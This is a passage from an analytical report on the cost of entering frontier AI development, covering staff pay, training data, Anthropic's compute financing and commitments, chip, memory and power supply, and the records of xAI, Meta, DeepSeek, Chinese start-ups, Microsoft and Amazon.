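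Anthropic probably pays a large part of this in shares. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, but Nolan reports an adjusted profit margin of 15 per cent, which leaves out stock-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. With revenue of $17 billion, stock-based pay works out at about $1.1 billion. If the $1.7 billion includes it, salaries and benefits cost about $600 million for the quarter, or $450,000 a year per employee. A newcomer would need to spend that much in cash and persuade people that its shares were worth having.

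The two Chinese developers that publish accounts pay much less:

| Company and period | Employees | Staff cost | Yearly cost per employee | Share of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 5,300 | $1.7 billion | $1.28 million | 10% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 385 | $48 million | $166,000 | 15% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 883 | $72 million | $163,000 | 23% |

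The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai show that each company employs fewer than a thousand people. Both get close to the frontier, so a newcomer does not need a workforce as large as Anthropic's, much of which serves customers.

The gap is narrower for people at the start of their careers. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American companies pay about twice as much. The rest of Anthropic's high average must come from the pay of senior staff and from shares that have risen sharply in value.

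### What it takes to hire from the leaders

A newcomer hiring experienced people from the leading companies has to compete with the shares they already own. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, its employees held an average of $44 million in shares, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*.

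The average is a little misleading, partly because early hires own much more than recent ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that the total behind it comes from multiplying about 2.8 billion shares by the listing price. About 1.8 billion of those shares are options, and the total doesn't subtract tax or what employees must pay to convert the options into stock.

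Only part of this wealth ties people to Anthropic. An employee who leaves usually keeps the shares already earned, so a rival has to replace only those still to come. The listing also makes it easier to leave, because employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone who has just become rich may be more willing to join a newcomer, but money alone will be a weaker reason to do so.

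Competition for staff in 2025 and 2026 produced much higher offers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In August, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers.

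Kabir describes another researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left in September 2026 after a year. Such packages normally pay out over several years, so Meta probably did not pay the full amount. Unlike a data centre, though, an expert can leave for a competitor and take along what they have learned.

### Why know-how is hard to buy without the people

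Much of what an experienced researcher knows is not written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it in full. In AI, it includes judging which results from a small experiment will hold at a thousand times the scale. It also includes deciding, when a model's errors suddenly jump during a large training run, whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier saved copy. Published papers seldom describe the many methods that failed before the one they report.

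Even know-how that people could write down is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge a secret method without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Builders also have little reason to sell their best methods to a competitor, and their staff sign confidentiality agreements. In practice, a newcomer hires people who already know the methods. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a rival, although it does protect trade secrets.

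Know-how also spreads in other ways. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI suggests that later developers benefit partly from knowing that something is possible.

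However, laboratories that know what to aim for still need to experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, use more compute for experiments than for final runs. Leading laboratories also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers and hiring their researchers.

The cost of experiments helps explain the extraordinary pay. Suppose a newcomer spends $20 billion a year on research compute, half of it on experiments. A team whose good judgement keeps it from wasting one experiment in ten saves $1 billion a year, enough to pay 16 people at the rate of Deitke's package. No public data show how many wasted experiments good judgement prevents, but a small share would be enough to justify the pay.

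### Could AI replace the experts?

AI models now do a growing share of AI research, which might let a newcomer manage with fewer experts. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI this way were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

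A newcomer can rent a released model to write training software, find faults in a cluster of chips and run routine experiments overnight. A team of 300 might then do work that once needed 1,000 people. The model helps most with general engineering, which it can learn from public code and papers. It helps less with the leaders' unpublished methods, because developers have good reason to keep those out of the models they sell.

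Replacing staff with AI would also save little compared with the total bill. Staff account for only 10 per cent of Anthropic's spending, so replacing every employee at no cost would cut its expenses by a tenth. At Z.ai, the saving would be less than a quarter. Either company would also have to pay for compute to run the AI systems, and for more compute to test their ideas, because they propose more experiments than people would.

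Builders can run these AI researchers more cheaply than their customers can. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that Anthropic's customers paid about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on inference, while its own researchers could use the same model at cost.

The leaders can also keep their best research models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for security reasons, and a builder has a stronger commercial motive to keep a research model from a competitor.

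AI systems that do research therefore make expertise cheaper without making it easier to catch up with the leading companies. They let a small team do more, which helps an organisation that only wants a competent model. But the leaders have better systems of this kind and much more compute to run them on, and their advantage will grow if AI takes over more of the work.

### A yearly budget for data and staff

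This budget is for a US newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier with a staff of 1,000. The pay levels are assumptions, chosen so that the average is close to Anthropic's. The data figures follow the contracts and rates above where these exist.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading scientists | 20 at $25 million | $500 million |
| Experienced researchers and engineers | 280 at $2 million | $560 million |
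| Junior researchers | 400 at $350,000 | $140 million |
| Security, legal and other staff | 300 at $250,000 | $75 million |
| Web text | Collection, storage and cleaning | $50 million |
| Books | 1 million at $30, including scanning | $30 million |
| Licensed archives | Somewhat more than the three large contracts above | $250 million |
| Expert work | 2 million hours at $120, including the recruiter's fee | $240 million |
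| Practice environments | Half of what Anthropic reportedly discussed | $500 million |
| Copyright claims | One settlement of $1.5 billion every ten years | $150 million |
| **Total** | | **$2.5 billion** |

Expert staff and training data would together cost $2.5 billion a year, with about half going to each. That is an eighth of the $20 billion a year that research compute would cost, and a twentieth of the $50 billion for a builder with a large customer business.

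The figure for leading scientists is the most doubtful. A scientist who already has $100 million in Anthropic shares may not change employers for $25 million a year. If all 20 insisted on $250 million each over four years, the budget would rise to about $3.2 billion.

A newcomer in China could spend far less. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent at a rate of about $240 million a year on everything except compute, a tenth of the American budget. An American company could also save on licences and environments, but it would struggle to hire staff at Chinese wages because OpenAI and Anthropic want to hire the same people.

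## Must the money be there at the start, and what can money not hurry?

A newcomer that plans to use $20 billion of compute a year can rent the computers instead of buying them. Outside investors now lend much of the money that pays for them. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

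Other companies pay for those chips and buildings. They can borrow the money because lenders expect Anthropic to keep paying rent for years. A newcomer has to persuade lenders that it will do the same.

### How Anthropic got a gigawatt of chips without buying them

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at only about $9 billion a year. The larger part pays for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom:

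1. Anthropic agrees to lease more than one gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks.
3. AI XPV buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Epoch expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.
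4. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what AI XPV still owes to most of the lenders, up to a reported $29 billion.

The lenders fall into three groups, which take different risks:

| Layer of debt | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
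| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Suppose Anthropic defaulted while AI XPV owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for half that amount. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all $17.25 billion from the sale, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.75 billion they were owed. The B lenders would lose everything. They would recover money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87 per cent of the debt, so they are relying almost entirely on Anthropic to pay.

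B pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2. This gap reflects both Broadcom's guarantee and A2's earlier place in the repayment queue, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on what the guarantee is worth. If Treasury yields are 4 per cent, the average interest rate on the whole loan is about 6 per cent, and repaying it in equal instalments over five years costs $8.2 billion a year. At 8.5 per cent, it would cost $8.8 billion. On that comparison, the guarantee cuts Anthropic's rent by no more than about 6 per cent.

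However, nobody knows whether investors would have lent the full amount at 8.5 per cent without Broadcom's guarantee. They lent $4.5 billion against Anthropic's promise to pay and the value of the racks, and $30 billion with the guarantee. The guarantee probably affected the size of the loan more than its interest rate.

The chips also need buildings, so five project companies borrowed another $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, rents the buildings and leases the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

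At one of these sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The lenders still charge 7.75 per cent, which Epoch attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's guarantee.

Broadcom and Google take these risks because they earn more when customers install more TPUs. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for several laboratories by 2028. According to the news site Forkast, a preliminary second deal worth $36 billion follows the same design.

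Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Interest, normally 9 per cent a year, is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. The B lenders charge a similar rate of 8.5 per cent, so borrowing on Anthropic's own credit cost about 9 per cent in 2026.

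Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic up to $35 billion more, on conditions that Zinner (2026) describes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google's $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer it if revenue falls short. Amazon's $15 billion comes in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones. Such money is easiest to get when a company is growing quickly.

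### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports from September to November 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at between $518 billion and $901 billion. The figures differ because Anthropic signed new contracts during those months and because the reports counted different things.

The lowest total comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, lists the parts:

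- **Google:** at least $111.1 billion
- **Amazon:** $110 billion
- **Microsoft:** $31.4 billion
- **Broadcom equipment leases:** $161.2 billion
- **SpaceX:** up to $84.5 billion
- **AMD, another chipmaker:** more than $20 billion

These add up to $518 billion. Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of this regardless of how much compute it uses, and the commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom make up exactly that share.

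*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) quotes the investor Tomasz Tunguz's figure of $637 billion. This is probably the sum of the cloud purchases and Broadcom leases in the October prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and the leases bring the total to $636 billion.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz both give about $800 billion. Their figures probably include a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves this sum out of its own table of commitments because the final amount depends on prices and deliveries.

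Anthropic published its own total for its compute commitments in November, first as $895.4 billion and a week later as $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | Source of the figures | What it includes | What Anthropic might avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Six suppliers, with SpaceX at its maximum | About a fifth, mostly the SpaceX rental |
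| $637 billion | October prospectus | Probably cloud purchases and Broadcom leases | Most of the SpaceX rental, by then up to $120.5 billion |
| About $800 billion | October prospectus | Probably the same, plus TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Most of the SpaceX rental and some of the later TPU capacity |
| $900.9 billion | November amendment | Purchase commitments and leases to 2045 | About $214 billion under contracts with exit rights or unmet conditions, and perhaps more |

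Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that the $214 billion comes from the $895.4 billion version of the total. The conditions include suppliers finding the money, sites and permits they need. Only $4.3 billion of the $214 billion falls due in the first year. That is less than six weeks of the SpaceX rent, so the $214 billion can't include much of that rental. If Anthropic's total counts the rental in full, the amount it could avoid is larger.

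Leaving the other large contracts is much harder. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel only the parts of the Microsoft contract that cover capacity Microsoft has failed to deliver, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

### The SpaceX rental

Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. Later deals will raise this to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expects to reach in December 2026. If the agreements run into 2029 as planned, it will pay up to $120.5 billion.

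Zinner reports that neither company can leave before the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one part and March for the other. After that, either can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, less than a fifth of the headline figure.

SpaceX has the same right to end the contract, and may want the chips for its own models. The rental costs $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at the third-quarter rate. A newcomer with a similar contract could lose most of its computing power within three months.

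### Money raised and money held

By Parekh's figures, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. Mowshowitz concludes that it has spent very little money. He is right in the sense that matters to investors, because customers' payments and suppliers' credit covered all but about $9 billion of what Anthropic had spent since its founding.

A newcomer could not do the same today, because Anthropic did its early work when its compute cost less than half a billion dollars a year.

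Most of the cash was also new. Almazora puts Anthropic's holdings at $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, and investors supplied $110.8 billion more in the next six months. Over the same period, Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. A large cash balance makes lease commitments of that size easier to believe.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. From then until the end of 2030, the payments average about $117 billion a year. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That and the $131.9 billion it held in September would cover about three years of payments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue.

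The danger for Anthropic is that its customers can leave much sooner than it can get out of its compute commitments. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn, and many can cut their spending with little or no notice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. A newcomer would have to make the same kind of bet without any sales to base a forecast on.

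### Could an unknown newcomer get these terms?

Anthropic's finances give a rough guide to how much money must be there at the start. At the end of 2025, it had up to $105 billion in fixed purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started. Its $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments covered about a fifth of that. The ratio was similar six months later.

A newcomer renting $20 billion of compute a year on five-year contracts would be committing to pay $100 billion. At Anthropic's ratio, it would need about $20 billion in hand. But Anthropic also had revenue of $9 billion a year and suppliers that owned its shares, and a company with neither should expect stricter terms. If suppliers asked for two years' rent in advance, it would need $40 billion before it started.

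Even Anthropic needed a guarantor for 87 per cent of its chip loan. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Volta, a computing supplier, was seven months old when it signed a $10 billion agreement with Anthropic. Forkast reports that the deal relied on a $1.3 billion letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, which moved risk from the start-up to the bank. Volta is a supplier rather than a builder, but its case suggests that a new builder would have the same difficulty showing that it could meet its obligations. Banks usually want collateral or a fee before they take on such a risk.

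The best chance for a newcomer is a supplier that gains from the newcomer's success. AMD, which is trying to win customers from Nvidia, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply two gigawatts of chips. A chipmaker might make a similar offer to a new laboratory with well-known founders, but would probably want shares in return and start with a much smaller order.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence supports this for companies with large revenues, like Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't show that lenders would support a company without revenue.

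### Chips and memory

Anthropic has more than $130 billion in the bank but still cannot get all the compute it wants. It tells investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and that it arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. In the third quarter it paid a premium for short-term capacity, which gave it access to computers that someone else had already installed but could not get new ones installed sooner.

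A few manufacturers determine how quickly the supply of AI processors can grow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory in large volumes, and they need years to build and equip a new factory.

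Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, SK hynix said it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. All three major memory makers invested in Anthropic in May 2026, which said these relationships would help it expand its compute reliably. A newcomer would compete for memory with a customer that the memory makers partly own.

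Large buyers also have to wait. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Cloud companies that run short may also serve their own AI products first. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its prospectus.

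### Power and construction

The local grid may take years to connect a data centre that needs a gigawatt, so many developers plan to generate their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, more than 90 times the capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Developers will struggle to build all of this on time because they need turbines from the same few manufacturers. By the end of 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, had sold nearly all its output through 2028.

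Power also requires longer commitments than chips do. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom for five years, but Global Data Center Hub finds that some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20. Under these contracts, Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and it covers fuel costs without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's contract to buy power. A newcomer might not exist in 20 years, so an energy company has good reason to refuse it such a contract.

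Construction takes one to two years at a good site. Epoch AI measures this from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts from when workers begin clearing land and assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is complete. In Abilene, Texas, developers began building a campus for OpenAI in June 2024 and opened the first part 15 months later, in September 2025. They planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in about two years.

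These times leave out the search for land, permits and a power connection, which can take longer than the building work. Renting from a developer that already has them saves time, but not always much. In July 2026, TeraWulf recorded a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, to be delivered in stages over 2027 and 2028, according to capefearadvisors.

| Way of getting compute | Approximate wait | Example |
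|---|---|---|
| Rent chips that another builder has installed | Up to 7 months | Anthropic and SpaceX, May to December 2026 |
| Order capacity from suppliers | 12–18 months | Anthropic's usual lead time |
| Lease space on a developer's site | 6–30 months | TeraWulf in Kentucky |
| Build a new site, to first operation | 15 months, after finding land and power | Abilene |
| Build a new site, to one gigawatt | About two years, after finding land and power | Epoch's estimate for large sites |

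Renting installed chips is the fastest of these, but it depends on finding an owner with a surplus. SpaceX could offer Anthropic a very large block of chips because it had built more than it needed for its own models. A newcomer would have to outbid Anthropic for the next such block.

### Who may buy the chips

A buyer outside the United States may also need the American government's permission. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to ship the most advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 the government extended the requirement to more countries, including much of the Middle East, and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever their data centres are.

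US policy on chip exports has changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip sales to most countries, and the Trump administration dropped them in May before they took effect. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A laboratory in China can also use domestic chips or rent foreign ones in another country, but a change in US policy could end the rental.

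Without a US export licence, money does little to help Gulf companies get advanced chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies have wealthy governments behind them and could have paid for many more. Even the full allowance would have given each far less computing power than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, was using at the time.

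## What have recent newcomers paid, and did they get in?

More than a dozen companies have tried to join the frontier group since 2021. Anthropic, founded that year, now leads the group. Elon Musk's xAI and Meta's rebuilt laboratory have each had tens of billions of dollars to spend and are still behind the leaders. A few Chinese companies have come about as close while spending far less, and most of the other start-ups have not shown a model near the frontier.

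### A yardstick for late 2026

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis scores models from most of these companies on one scale. When the current version came out on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model came next with 50. Three weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, and only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above it, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Newcomers should therefore be compared with a frontier score of at least 62.

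Older scores are not comparable with these, but they show when each newcomer first came close. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) treated the edge of the frontier as 51 points on the version then in use. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached it before June. Z.ai, SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot all passed it within six weeks, but Google had not yet.

Most newcomers fell further behind the leader on the new version of the index. The best open-weight model trailed by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. Developers can't easily prepare for the new tests, because 60 per cent of the index now rests on private questions or hidden answers. Newcomers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or their models may be weaker at the scientific work that now counts for more. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro offers some support for the second explanation, since it came first of all models on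 one coding test but scored barely half as much as the leader on scientific research tasks.

### xAI spent $59 billion

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It bought the social network X in March 2025 and became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. xAI's costs are public because SpaceX sold shares in June.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports AI capital expenditure of $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX spent another $15.8 billion in the second quarter, according to *SpaceX上市后首份财报营收增92%大超预期* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The total is about $59 billion, more than half of it spent in the second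 and third quarters of 2026.

The AI business also made operating losses of $15.6 billion between the start of 2023 and June 2026. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because the losses include depreciation on the same chips. They also include X, which probably accounts for most of the $4 billion lost in 2023, when xAI was only months old. Without depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off charges, the AI business lost $1.2 billion in 2025. Hardware was by far the largest cost of getting in.

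xAI released its first model, Grok-1, after eight months, but that model was well behind GPT-4. Its first to compete with the best was Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after the company began. By the end of March that year, it had put $8.7 billion into hardware and buildings. Speed helped. SpaceX says that xAI had the first part of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days by reusing an empty factory.

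xAI found it harder to stay in the group than to join it. In March 2026, it ranked second in the Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives it 1,495 points against Anthropic's 1,503, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 51 per cent of the time. But Grok 4.3, released in April 2026, scored just 38 on the Intelligence Index, which relies more on long practical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 reached 61 in August, two points behind the leader. On the new index in October, no Grok model can have scored above 50, because Google's model came next after the top five.

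xAI's hardware has kept its value better than the company has kept its place in the rankings. In the first quarter of 2026, xAI and X together brought in only $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). By the third quarter, the AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion, which includes computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). A builder that falls behind can still rent out its chips while demand is this strong, but money spent on salaries and failed training runs leaves it nothing to rent.

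Gerut cites analysts' forecasts that SpaceX's total capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028.

### Meta started again with more chips than OpenAI

Meta had money, chips and a respected research group before 2025, but still fell behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then made very large pay offers to researchers at rival companies.

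The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 reached the 51-point line in July, 13 months after the restart. By 2 September a limited preview of Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

Meta released a more capable series in October, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as a frontier model. The new index supports that description less. Muse Wonder scored 44, about 18 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). It cost $6.95 per test task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 55 for $1.27. Meta does better among cheap models, where its small Muse Ember matches Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task.

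The cost of Meta's restart is hard to estimate. The whole company's capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 Meta told investors to expect $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. Some of that money still pays for computing that selects posts and advertisements. Even if only half went to the new laboratory, Meta would have spent more on it in 18 months than xAI spent in its first three years.

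### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek is the usual example of a newcomer that spent far less. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, published in December 2024, said that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

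The same report said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and the price of the chips. The run used 2,048 chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster would have cost $82 million, about 15 times the headline figure. High-Flyer had budgeted about 1 billion yuan ($150 million) for an earlier computing cluster in 2021, before DeepSeek existed.

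The highest well-known estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, which calculated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this figure, which depends on how many chips the two companies had. The $5.6 million is a believable price for one training run by an experienced team that already had a cluster, but it would not have been enough for a newcomer to start DeepSeek.

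DeepSeek came close to the frontier in January 2025, 18 months after the company began, when it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. OpenAI had first shown o1 four months earlier. DeepSeek has since slipped. In March 2026 it ranked sixth in the Arena with 1,424 points, far enough behind Anthropic that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time. In November its V4.1 Flash scored 33 on the Intelligence Index, roughly 29 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. "Flash" usually marks a smaller and cheaper model, so DeepSeek may be able to build a better model than V4.1 Flash.

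### Three Chinese start-ups

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. MiniMax started at the end of 2021 and Moonshot in March 2023. None of them had a parent company with profits to spend.

Epoch AI finds from Z.ai's published accounts that the company had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent almost $12 for every dollar it earned. MiniMax spent about $6 and Anthropic about $2. At those rates, Z.ai was spending roughly $570 million a year more than it earned, and MiniMax $350 million. In January 2026, Z.ai raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and MiniMax raised about $620 million. That would cover the gap for about a year at Z.ai and nearly two at MiniMax, if neither increased its spending.

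Z.ai took seven years to reach the 51-point line, which it did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, even though the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025 that made American chips harder to get. Its newer GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the October index, 26 points behind the leader, but that gap exaggerates its weakness for some uses. On hacking and other security tasks, it trails the best closed models by only six or seven months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

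MiniMax has not matched Z.ai. It was not among the six laboratories past the 51-point line in July. In October, no model with published parameters scored above 32, so MiniMax's open models were at least 26 points behind.

Moonshot has done best of the three. It raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, mostly from Alibaba, and another $500 million around the end of 2025. Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that on 35 tests Moonshot chose and published itself, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. K3 also did well on the independent Intelligence Index, where it scored 57, three points behind Fable 5. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version of the index, two points more than Meta's Muse Wonder.

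The best newcomers are similarly far behind on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI reports that Kimi K3, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored between 155 and 158 in August, and that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Earlier in the year, it found that a gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of about four months. At that rate, the three August models were eight or nine months behind the November record, though about three of those months had passed since their release.

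### Microsoft and Amazon

Money and chips alone are not enough to make a company a frontier builder. Microsoft spent about $88 billion on capital projects in the year to June 2025, and Amazon about $130 billion in 2025. Each owns some of the largest AI data centres in the world, but neither is a frontier builder yet.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited its freedom to pursue very advanced AI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released MAI-1-preview, its first large in-house language model. It trained the model on about 15,000 H100 chips, which had a fortieth of the computing power that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The model entered the Arena in 13th place.

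Amazon had no such contract. It introduced its Nova models in December 2024 and a second generation a year later, and has marketed them largely on their low prices. Neither company was among the six past the 51-point line in July 2026.

They may not have tried very hard. Both companies earn money by renting chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they give up that income on any chip they keep for themselves. Epoch AI knows little about how much computing either company gives to its own models, but thinks it could be a lot. Either way, their record shows that a rich company with data centres does not automatically become a frontier builder.

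### Start-ups that stopped short

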